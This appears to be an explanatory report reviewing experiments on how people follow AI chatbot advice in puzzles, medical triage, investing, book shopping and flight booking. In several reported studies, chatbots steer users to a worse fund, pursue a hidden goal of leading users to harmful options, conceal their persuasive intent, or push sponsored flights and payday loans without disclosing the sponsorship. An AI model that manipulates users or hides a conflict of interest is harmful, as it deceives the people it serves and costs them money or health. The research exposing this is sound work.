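A gap of 34 percentage points is large compared with the effects of preference and trust in the investment experiments. But nobody assigned people to be confident or unsure, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, generally hesitant people may both report low confidence and defer easily to anyone.

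Participants became less confident after seeing the conflicting advice, and those who rejected the advice lost more confidence than those who accepted it. Disagreement from an AI can therefore affect people who don't follow its advice. They may hesitate longer or ask someone else, but a researcher who looks only at their final answers would record no influence.

However, every group in the experiment received advice, so it cannot show how much confidence would have fallen without it. Being asked to reconsider a prediction might be enough to make people less sure of it. The experiment also does not show that people reacted to the AI in particular, because nobody received the same estimate from a human.

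### Advice that readers rate highly

When people judge advice without knowing its source, they often prefer what a model wrote. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared models' advice with popular advice on Reddit. They took 50 posts from a forum about self-discipline and collected four replies to each: the comment with the highest score, another highly ranked comment, and answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5. People who give advice in their work, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, rated the replies.

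The raters scored each reply on seven-point scales for qualities such as clarity, likely effectiveness and respect. They then ranked the four replies by overall effectiveness and likely long-term benefit. Both models' replies ranked above the top Reddit comment, with a wider margin on long-term benefit. Raters were more likely to think the models' replies were AI-written than the human ones, but they still preferred the models' replies.

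Some of this advantage may come from more polished writing. In a second study, Kumar and colleagues had a language model revise both human and AI replies. The revised human comments scored best overall, while the revised GPT-4o replies scored highest on long-term benefit. GPT-4o had also outscored the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, so progress on standard AI benchmarks doesn't guarantee advice that people rate more highly.

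None of the raters had to act on the advice, which may have led them to rate AI more favorably. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* describes a meta-analysis that separates bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from decision-makers, who must choose whether to follow it. Bystanders considered AI advice as valid as human advice, but decision-makers generally preferred advice from a human. High ratings from bystanders are therefore a poor predictor of what decision-makers will do.

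A person's rating of an advisor or its advice can fail to predict whether they follow the advice. In Landes and colleagues' moral dilemmas, people who had found a chatbot useless followed its later advice about as closely as people who had found it useful. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, participants rated ChatGPT as more trustworthy than human advisors, but its advice did not detectably change their donations. Quality matters when advice is very poor, since absurd reasons pushed people away from a recommendation. Above that level, people have not reliably followed better-rated advice more.

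### Which of these predicts uptake?

People's stated preference between advisors predicts reasonably well which one they will choose, but it poorly predicts how they will use advice they have already received. General trust in AI predicts this little better. Someone who distrusts AI companies and worries about their job may still believe that a chatbot is right about an index fund. Trust in the particular piece of advice is a better predictor. In the population quiz by Colombatto and colleagues, people who trusted ChatGPT's advice on the task switched to it more often, and Stradi and Verdickt's participants moved less towards forecasts they found less credible.

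Intention to follow advice predicted advice-taking better than preference did in the investment experiments on Musso's poster, and it was the strongest predictor of reported uptake in the UK trial. This is useful for forecasting but explains little, because someone who intends to follow a recommendation has already largely made up their mind.

Whether advice agrees with a person's first view predicts what they will end up doing, as first preferences did in the donation experiment, but not how much the advice will influence them. When the advice conflicts with that view, the best available predictor of its influence is how sure the person was initially, although the evidence for this comes mainly from one experiment with scripted advice.

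Distrust of AI therefore does little to protect someone who has already asked a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject, because they may have no confident answer of their own to weigh against its advice. Nearly all these experiments gave people the advice whether or not they would have sought it, so they don't measure how much distrust protects people by keeping them from asking.

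## Can people tell good advice from bad?

Following a chatbot's advice can improve or worsen people's decisions, depending on whether the advice is better or worse than their own judgement. People do better if they can tell which recommendations to reject.

Suppose someone answers 60% of questions correctly without help and adopts a chatbot's answer 80% of the time, whether or not it is right. On the other 20% of questions, they keep their own answer. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, the person's final accuracy is:

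0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.64 + 0.12 = 76%

If the chatbot is right only 30% of the time, it is:

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.24 + 0.12 = 36%

The same habit gains the person 16 percentage points in the first case and costs them 24 in the second.

Now suppose the person can partly tell good answers from bad, and adopts 80% of the right ones but only 30% of the wrong ones. When the chatbot is right, they end up right either by adopting its answer (80%) or by keeping a correct answer of their own (20% × 60% = 12%), which makes 92%. When the chatbot is wrong, they are right only if they reject its answer and their own is correct (70% × 60% = 42%). With a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, their accuracy is:

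0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.736 + 0.084 = 82%

| Final accuracy (invented figures) | Chatbot right 80% of the time | Chatbot right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts 80% of all answers | 76% | 36% |
| Adopts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones | 82% | 57% |

The 82% accuracy is higher than either the person or the chatbot would achieve alone. Someone who adopts the chatbot's right and wrong answers equally often can't achieve this, because their accuracy with advice is an average of their accuracy alone and the chatbot's. The calculation assumes that the person does equally well on the questions the chatbot gets right and the ones it gets wrong. In practice, both may get the same hard questions wrong.

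The overall rate at which people follow advice therefore can't show whether they can tell right advice from wrong. Researchers need separate rates for right and wrong advice. The gap between the two is 50 percentage points in the example and much smaller in most experiments.

### Uptake of right and wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured both rates using puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which have tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

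In the first experiment, 359 people tried seven puzzles in a laboratory; 121 worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way. People with access to the chat opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

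Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Two further experiments, with 485 and 450 people, tested whether time pressure increased it and whether rewarding accuracy while giving immediate feedback on each answer reduced it.

| Condition | Right answers adopted | Wrong answers adopted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
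| Second experiment, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

Under time pressure, people adopted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, although the change in the gap between the two rates was small enough to be chance. The reward and feedback had a much clearer effect. People can apparently reject more bad answers when they have a reason to check and can see their mistakes, but the experiment can't separate the two causes. Even with the reward and feedback, they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% of those they tried without it.

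How often people give the chatbot's wrong answers overstates its influence, because some would have given the same tempting answers anyway, so accuracy is a better measure. In the first experiment, people who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. These averages include puzzles on which people never opened the chat. If access made no difference unless they opened it, consulting the chatbot raised accuracy by about 46 percentage points when it was right (25.2 / 0.544) and lowered it by about 27 when it was wrong (14.3 / 0.528).

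People weren't necessarily foolish to rely on the chatbot. On the same figures, if it is right a share q of the time, people with access solve 71.0q + 31.5(1 − q) per cent of the puzzles, which exceeds 45.8% whenever q is above about 36%. A chatbot that was right only half the time would still have helped on average, and most people probably expected better than that. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a more accurate system can be sensible. Their experiments recorded people's answers but not their reasoning, so some participants may have read the wrong explanation carefully and found it convincing.

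People with the chatbot were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for those without it. Chatbot users' confidence did not fall significantly as the chatbot gave more wrong answers, which suggests that they mostly did not notice the errors.

People who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and adopted more of its wrong answers. The link between general trust and uptake was stronger than in the investment experiments. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so the trust they reported may partly reflect how they had just used the chatbot. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test were more likely to reject the chatbot's wrong answers.

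*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similarly small gap between how often people followed right and wrong advice from an AI that was right in 75% of cases. With one version of the interface, people followed 67.8% of the right advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% and 64.6%. The second version made people more willing to follow the AI but hardly better at choosing when to do so, as the gap was 12.8 points rather than 11.6. About two thirds of the advice that people rejected was right, so they often relied on the AI too little.

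### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Sometimes the sensible answer to a question is "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether access to AI makes people less willing to give that answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always make up a wrong answer.

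Some participants had no AI. The others could ask for the model's answer or, in the last experiment, saw it automatically. Everyone could decline any question. In the first experiment, participants without AI declined 36% of the questions, while those with AI declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%.

When no money was at stake, access to AI cut the share of questions people answered correctly from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the second experiment, the only one to measure confidence, access to AI raised people's average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

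Some people must have abandoned an answer that they knew or could have guessed in favor of the model's. If people had used the model's answers only in place of "I don't know", they would have given as many correct answers as before, but they gave far fewer. On average across the last three experiments, wrong answers rose from about 44% of all questions to about 89%.

In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so answering was worthwhile only if they had a better than even chance of being right. People with AI still answered nearly every question. By a rough calculation from the averages in the second experiment, they lost about 38 cents per person over the six questions, compared with 8 cents for people without AI.

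The stakes helped a little. People asked for the model's answer less often, and their average accuracy with AI rose from about 9% to 16%, which was still well below the accuracy of people who had no AI.

These experiments can't measure how well people distinguish good advice from bad, because nearly all the advice was wrong. Someone who expects a chatbot to answer film questions better than they can would also accept wrong advice, and that expectation is usually reasonable. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the same questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest one, which asked what vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. The experiments do show that people who lack the knowledge to check a wrong answer tend to accept it and feel sure of it.

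### Learning from a chatbot's mistakes

Someone who uses the same chatbot every day might learn how far to trust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Participants answered all 30, discussed five with an advisor for up to five minutes each, and could then change their answers. In the first four conversations, the advisor argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth showed how much participants relied on the advisor after that experience.

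When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the consistently right model 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they did not learn to tell the two apart. Although the wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%, the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive.

People relied heavily on the model from the start, before they had evidence that it was accurate, and relied on it less when they saw evidence of mistakes. They relied more on models than on human advisors (83% versus 65%) when they received feedback in both cases.

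The model's arguments for correct answers were more persuasive than its arguments for wrong ones only when people were already very confident in their own answer. Similarly, in the moral-advice experiments by Landes and colleagues, advice with good reasons was not significantly more persuasive than advice with no reasons.

Jones and colleagues deliberately chose questions that people find difficult. In a preliminary test, students answered 47% correctly, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. People may be better at spotting bad arguments about subjects they know, but they often ask for advice because they don't know the subject. In real life, the feedback that helped these participants may also come late or not at all. Someone who stays home with a headache on a chatbot's advice and recovers still doesn't know whether the advice was good.

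### Health decisions by the public

In the puzzle experiments, the chatbot had all the information it needed, but a patient has to decide which symptoms to mention before a chatbot can give useful advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied the whole process, from describing symptoms to choosing what to do.

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms.

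The researchers then asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in one or two of these scenarios, choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group relied on internet searches or their own knowledge.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
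|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People in the control group | Better than with the models | No detectable difference from the models |

People using the models were no better than the control group at deciding what to do, and worse at identifying what might be wrong. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies that a little under half of its answers named one.

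The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of the conversations, compared with 94.9% when they had the full scenario. Many people then left the relevant condition out of their final answers, even though the model had mentioned it.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely to find out what went wrong in the first stage. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the answers they could get.

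The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. A model correctly advised one to seek emergency care but advised the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave someone in the UK study an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The second stage tests more directly whether people can tell good advice from bad. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. They therefore did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

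Even when given the full scenario, the models recommended the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, so someone who passed on every detail and followed every recommendation would still often have chosen wrongly. Both the control group and the people using the models tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

The participants were not ill, and received £2.25 for taking part. Someone with a frightening headache may describe it more fully than someone who has only read about it in a scenario, but may also be too worried to think clearly. The experiment measures how people use a chatbot to make medical decisions in hypothetical cases, so it doesn't show what patients do.

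The researchers also replaced the human participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients identified a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their results on a given scenario did little to predict people's results on it. Developers who test medical chatbots only on simulated patients may therefore miss the scenarios in which real users go wrong.

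### Why bad medical advice can look good

Readers can find inaccurate medical advice convincing. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated answers to medical questions without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written them. They rated even the AI's low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and were similarly willing to act on them.

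The participants may have had some ability to judge quality. They rated the AI's high-accuracy answers significantly higher than the doctors' on most measures, while they rated its low-accuracy answers only slightly higher, a difference that could have been due to chance. But a patient reading a low-accuracy answer would have had little reason to reject it. The study measured ratings and stated intentions, and nobody in it had to follow the advice.

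A small comparison in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) suggests that laypeople miss differences in quality partly because better answers can be harder to understand. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated several models' answers to questions written in the style of a patient. The physicians clearly distinguished the better models from the worse ones, while the laypeople rated all of them favourably. Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated those answers as more accurate and complete. With Gemini, however, laypeople tended to trust answers more when physicians rated them as more accurate. Ten laypeople, most of them young, are too few to establish either pattern.

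A chatbot's manner can also affect how people respond to false claims. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 American adults use an AI health assistant that mixed false claims into its answers. According to the Russian newspaper *Vek*, the researchers presented the assistant, called Aida, as a new product built on ChatGPT, but every participant went through the same scripted conversation. In the more conversational version, Aida greeted people, made small talk, referred back to earlier details and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if typing.

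People trusted the conversational version of Aida more because they were less likely to see it as rigid and mechanical. They did not consider it more accurate or objective. Its friendliness therefore seems to have removed a reason for caution.

Liao and Sundar also varied whether people could check the information. One group had no way to check it, and a second saw a button that did not work. A third group had to use a working button, and a fourth could choose whether to use it. The button that didn't work had almost no effect on trust. People who checked the claims found them much less credible, but only 61 of the 122 people who could choose checked them.

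Those 61 may already have been more suspicious, so the group that had to check provides better evidence that checking works. But all the claims that people could check were false, so the experiment can't show whether checking would also have increased their trust in accurate advice or just made them doubt whatever they looked up. It also measured trust and credibility, and a person who doubts a health claim may still act on it.

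### Would better models solve the problem?

Several of these results come from experiments in which the researchers controlled the advice. Shaw and Nave used GPT-4o but decided which of its answers would be wrong, and Liao and Sundar scripted the advice, so newer models would not change what those participants read. These experiments don't estimate how often people get wrong advice in ordinary life, which would change with newer models.

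The medical results depend more on which models were tested. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the low-accuracy medical answers are also from 2024 or earlier. Current models know more medicine and make fewer simple mistakes. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but are unsure whether real users would benefit or the gap between test scores and users' results would widen.

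Tests of newer models suggest that the user's description is now the larger problem, at least in emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 112 case descriptions. The chatbots recognised nearly all the emergencies when the description contained enough information, but often treated milder cases as more urgent than they were. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the older models tested, recognised 26 of 28 emergencies but correctly classified only 13 of the 28 least urgent cases. Each case was a single prepared message, so the study doesn't show how the chatbots would have handled a patient who left out the most important symptom.

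Doctors deal with this by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors reached the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases from just the referral letter and the patient's history. The paper argues that researchers should test whether a medical chatbot asks the key questions before it gives advice, and whether it corrects a patient's unsafe plan. A model that did both could reduce the first loss that Bean and colleagues found, but people would still have to choose among its suggestions.

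When advice is accurate enough, rejecting right answers also lowers people's accuracy more than accepting wrong ones does. If the chatbot in the opening example is right 95% of the time, the person who adopts 80% of all its answers is right 88% of the time, and the person who can partly tell right answers from wrong ones is right 89.5% of the time. Someone who adopts every answer does better than either, at 95%.

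That calculation counts every question equally, but some medical mistakes do much more harm than others. Advice to lie down in a dark room could kill someone with a bleed on the brain, while a needless trip to the doctor takes an afternoon. People may also find it harder to stay alert for errors they rarely see. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants became more cautious only after feedback showed them that the model was wrong, and people using a chatbot that is right 95% of the time would rarely get such feedback.

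## Can whoever runs the chatbot steer the user's choice?

A company that runs a chatbot writes its system prompt and may profit from what it recommends, whereas nobody profited from the chatbot's mistakes in the experiments on right and wrong answers. When Mezzi edited its assistant's instructions, investors' purchases shifted towards index funds, which are a sensible choice for most of them. Greubel and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can also lead people to a product certain to leave them worse off.

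### Two funds that track the same index

It is usually hard to prove that someone bought the wrong investment, because the answer depends on how much risk they wanted and what the market did next. Greubel and colleagues avoided this problem by offering two funds that tracked the same index and differed only in their fees. Each fund took a fixed fee from every purchase and a percentage of the investment's value at the end. For a single purchase of x, the investor finally receives:

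final amount = (x − purchase fee) × growth × (1 − end fee)

Growth is the factor by which the index has changed, such as 2 if it has doubled. It is the same for both funds, so it can't affect which one pays more.

Suppose fund A charges 1 per purchase and 10% at the end, while fund B charges 5 and 2%. Ignoring growth, an investment of x pays out (x − 1) × 0.90 in A and (x − 5) × 0.98 in B. These are equal when 0.08x = 4, so x = 50.

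| Invested (invented fees) | A, index unchanged | B, index unchanged | A, index doubles | B, index doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26.10 | 24.50 | 52.20 | 49.00 |
| 50 | 44.10 | 44.10 | 88.20 | 88.20 |
| 80 | 71.10 | 73.50 | 142.20 | 147.00 |

Fund A is better for payments below 50, because B's purchase fee takes a large share of a small payment. Above 50, B is better because A's 10% charge costs more on a large payment. The same holds for a savings plan with equal payments, since each payment grows by the same factor in either fund.

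In the experiment, one fund charged a fixed fee of 2 units plus 9% of the amount invested, and the other charged 6 units plus 3%. The first fund was cheaper for investments below about 67 units, and the second was cheaper above that. Participants decided how much to invest in each of six periods, from 15 to 100 units, before they saw the exact fees, so the researchers knew which fund was better for each person.

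### When the chatbot promoted the worse fund

In April and May 2026, 300 investors chose between two funds without advice, and another 600 chose after chatting with an AI advisor based on GPT-5 mini. The researchers picked one of the funds at random and used the system prompt to instruct the advisor to promote it, without suggesting any arguments. When they asked the model neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time.

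Other investors got advice either from a chatbot presented as their bank's or from a person who earned £2.50 if the investor chose a particular fund.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when advice promoted it | Chose the better fund when advice promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Paid lay advisor | 80.1% | 48.8% |
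| Paid professional advisor | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised this share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one.

Bad advice changed more choices than good advice (29.3 versus 23.6 percentage points) because it had more people to win over. Only 36.3% of investors would have chosen the worse fund on their own, and good advice corrected about 65% of those mistakes (23.6 / 36.3). Bad advice misled about 46% of the investors who would have chosen well (29.3 / 63.7). Both rates assume that nobody moved against the advice. Investors seem to have resisted bad advice somewhat more than good advice, but not enough to keep it from misleading many of them.

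However, they had little reason to check, because choosing the worse fund cost an investor less than 9p, by a rough calculation from the fees and the index's average growth. Someone choosing a pension might do the arithmetic or ask a second advisor. But real fees can also look too small to matter, even though they add up over decades.

The fall was largest among people who invested 67 or more. Without advice, 88% of them chose the better fund, but only 48% did so when a chatbot promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues conclude that financial literacy alone may not protect investors. But many of these people may simply have picked the fund with the lower percentage fee, which was the better choice for large investments. That would also explain why only 28% of those who invested less than 67 chose the better fund without advice. When the chatbot promoted the better fund, this figure rose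 to 74% with the neutral chatbot and 86% with the bank's.

### Disclosing the bank's interest

The researchers expected people to be more sceptical of the bank's chatbot. Another participant played the bank and earned a £2.50 bonus if the investor chose the promoted fund. Investors knew the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not its size or which fund triggered it.

This disclosure did not detectably weaken the chatbot's influence. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of people choosing the better fund was 0.8 percentage points higher with the bank's chatbot than with the neutral one (95% confidence interval roughly −7 to +9). Disclosure may have helped a little, but it can't have undone most of the 29-point fall.

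The disclosure was also partial, because it didn't tell investors which fund the bank preferred. Without knowing that, they couldn't correct for the bank's bias. They could only give the advice less weight overall, whether it was good or bad. The experiment doesn't show what investors would have done if they had known that the bank earned money only from the fund its chatbot was recommending.

### Why human advisors were less persuasive

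Paid lay advisors swayed investors toward both the better fund and the worse one, but less than the bank's chatbot did. The chatbot raised the share of investors choosing the better fund by 9.9 percentage points more when it promoted that fund, and the share choosing the worse fund by 13.6 points more when it promoted the worse fund.

Lay advisors may not understand fund fees, so the researchers also recruited 200 people who said they were financial advisors. These professionals came closer than the lay advisors to matching the chatbots' influence. When they promoted the worse fund, the share of investors who chose the better one was 3.6 percentage points higher than with the two chatbots combined, which could easily be due to chance. When they promoted the better fund, that share was 6.4 points lower, which is only weak evidence of a real difference. Each comparison includes about 100 investors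 with a professional advisor, so the experiment can't establish that chatbots are more persuasive than professionals.

In the transcripts, investors talked to chatbots no longer than to human advisors, so conversation length does not explain the chatbots' advantage. Investors most often sent just one message to either kind of advisor. Chatbots mentioned fees somewhat more often (in 91% of conversations, compared with 81% for human advisors), but such differences in argument did not explain their advantage either.

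GPT-5 mini then rated each transcript's persuasiveness from 1 to 9 without being told whether the advisor was human. The chatbots averaged 6.2 and the human advisors 4.7. Adjusting for these scores reduced the chatbots' advantage from 12.2 points to 2.2, but the advantage was 6.3 points after also adjusting for features of the language such as tone.

This is weak evidence that the chatbots simply argued better. GPT-5 mini was rating advice it had written itself, and may have rated its own style more highly. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave broadly similar results, but it is also a language model. Investors also knew whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so they may have trusted the AI more with a calculation, whatever it wrote.

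### Sponsored books

A shop may gain more from steering people between ordinary products than from selling an obviously bad one. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose one from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, without telling most participants. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

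| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

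Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Replacing a search page with a chatbot had little effect by itself on the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but telling the chatbot to persuade them more than doubled that share. Only 22% of the people who talked to the persuading chatbot reported noticing any bias. The five models did not differ detectably.

The chatbots mostly promoted sponsored books without lying. They described these books in 67 more words on average and matched them to the reader's tastes, while adding caveats to the other books or describing them flatly. Playing down the alternatives was more closely linked to success than praising the sponsored book. But the models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this correlation does not show which tactic worked.

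When the models were told to hide their intent, they toned down these tactics and persuaded fewer people, so a company that wants to avoid detection may have to give up some influence. Even then, the share of people who chose a sponsored book was 14 percentage points higher than with neutral descriptions.

It is less clear that anyone was worse off. After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Only 30 to 39% kept it, with no clear difference between the groups, even though books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. Participants apparently didn't value their choice highly, whoever had influenced it, though Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots had created real conviction. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by only 1 point in the search-page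 group.

An earlier experiment found that a chatbot could steer shoppers. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had people discuss two products with a GPT-4-based assistant that subtly promoted one of them and was told not to lie. They estimated that about 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had promoted the other product. The comparable figure for the neutral chatbot in the fund experiment is 53 percentage points (87.2 − 34.4), though the shoppers' purchases were hypothetical.

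### Models with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a more openly harmful goal. The 233 participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase might come with a subscription that eventually exceeded the buyer's budget, and a harmful response to a conflict might be to blame oneself.

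Participants rated the options, talked to the model for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. One version of the model had instructions to help the user. Another had a hidden scoring system that gave it 100 points for leading the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for another, and none for the good one. A third had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

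In the emotional scenarios, people's preferences moved to a harmful option in 42% of cases when the chatbot had a hidden aim and in 13% with the helpful version. For purchases, the paper's results section gives about 61% and 28%, but its abstract gives 62% and 36%. These figures include people who switched from one harmful option to another, as well as those the model talked out of a good choice.

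The list of tactics did not make the model more effective at changing decisions, and it may have made the manipulation more obvious. In the purchase scenarios, 29% of people who talked to the version with the list mentioned in their comments signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% for the version with only the hidden aim. Most people in both groups still called the model helpful.

Participants made only hypothetical choices, on behalf of an imaginary user with fixed needs. The model also had their scores on a personality test. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about behaviour than the fund experiment, but it suggests that an operator wouldn't need expertise in manipulation, because a goal in the system prompt was enough to steer participants' choices.

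### Will models go along with it?

An operator can steer users only if the model follows the operator's instructions. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt encouraged each model to favour certain airlines but let it decide. When the user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a flight on one airline and a sponsored flight on another that cost almost twice as much.

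Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, the models recommended it more often to users whose requests suggested they were well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%).

In another test, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. All the models sometimes brought up the sponsored alternative anyway. The researchers detected no false statements about either flight, but when models mentioned the sponsored one, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never disclosed it, though it had recommended sponsored flights less often than most models. A model that gives fairly good recommendations may still be bad at disclosing a conflict of interest.

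The researchers also had a user in serious financial trouble ask for help. In the system prompt, they told the models to promote payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.5 did so at most 1% of the time.

Operators can also instruct models to protect users. Most models recommended the sponsored flight less often when told to act only in the customer's interest, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often. Companies have since released newer models, so these percentages may be out of date. The tests had no human users, so they can't show how many people would have bought the flight or taken the loan.

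### What disclosure achieves

In these studies, disclosure helped people notice promotion more than it helped them resist it. The warning and "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop raised the detection score from 17.9% to 35.1%. The share choosing a sponsored book fell by only 5.7 points, with a confidence interval of about −12 to +1, so the effect on choices could be zero or modestly useful. The groups with and without labels were also in separate studies a few weeks apart, which makes the comparison a little less reliable.

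About 61% of participants in Werner and colleagues' experiment noticed the assistant's steering. It still influenced their choices, though less than it influenced the choices of participants who didn't notice it.

A likely reason is that a label identifies the sponsored product but doesn't supply what the chatbot left out about the alternatives. Readers who know that a book is sponsored still have only a dull description of the other four. Asking for a fair comparison may work better, though it protects only people who think to ask. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a follow-up to the flight tests, reports that a short request from the user cut sponsored recommendations to zero in two OpenAI models and by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source models.

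Disclosure might also lead some people to choose another advisor, but these experiments couldn't measure that because participants had to use the one they were given.

### What companies and regulators have said

OpenAI started showing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026. They appear on the free and low-cost versions, according to *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026). By 21 October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000.

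OpenAI argues that adverts can help people discover products they might have missed, and says it follows a set of advertising principles. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI's advertising rules changed four times between March and August. *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the company was testing display adverts by October.

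A company can sell adverts without telling its model to favour the advertisers. If the adverts stay separate from the model's text, the closest comparison in the bookshop study is the chatbot that placed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, which had little effect. The large effects came from instructions to persuade, and users can't see whether a system prompt contains such instructions.

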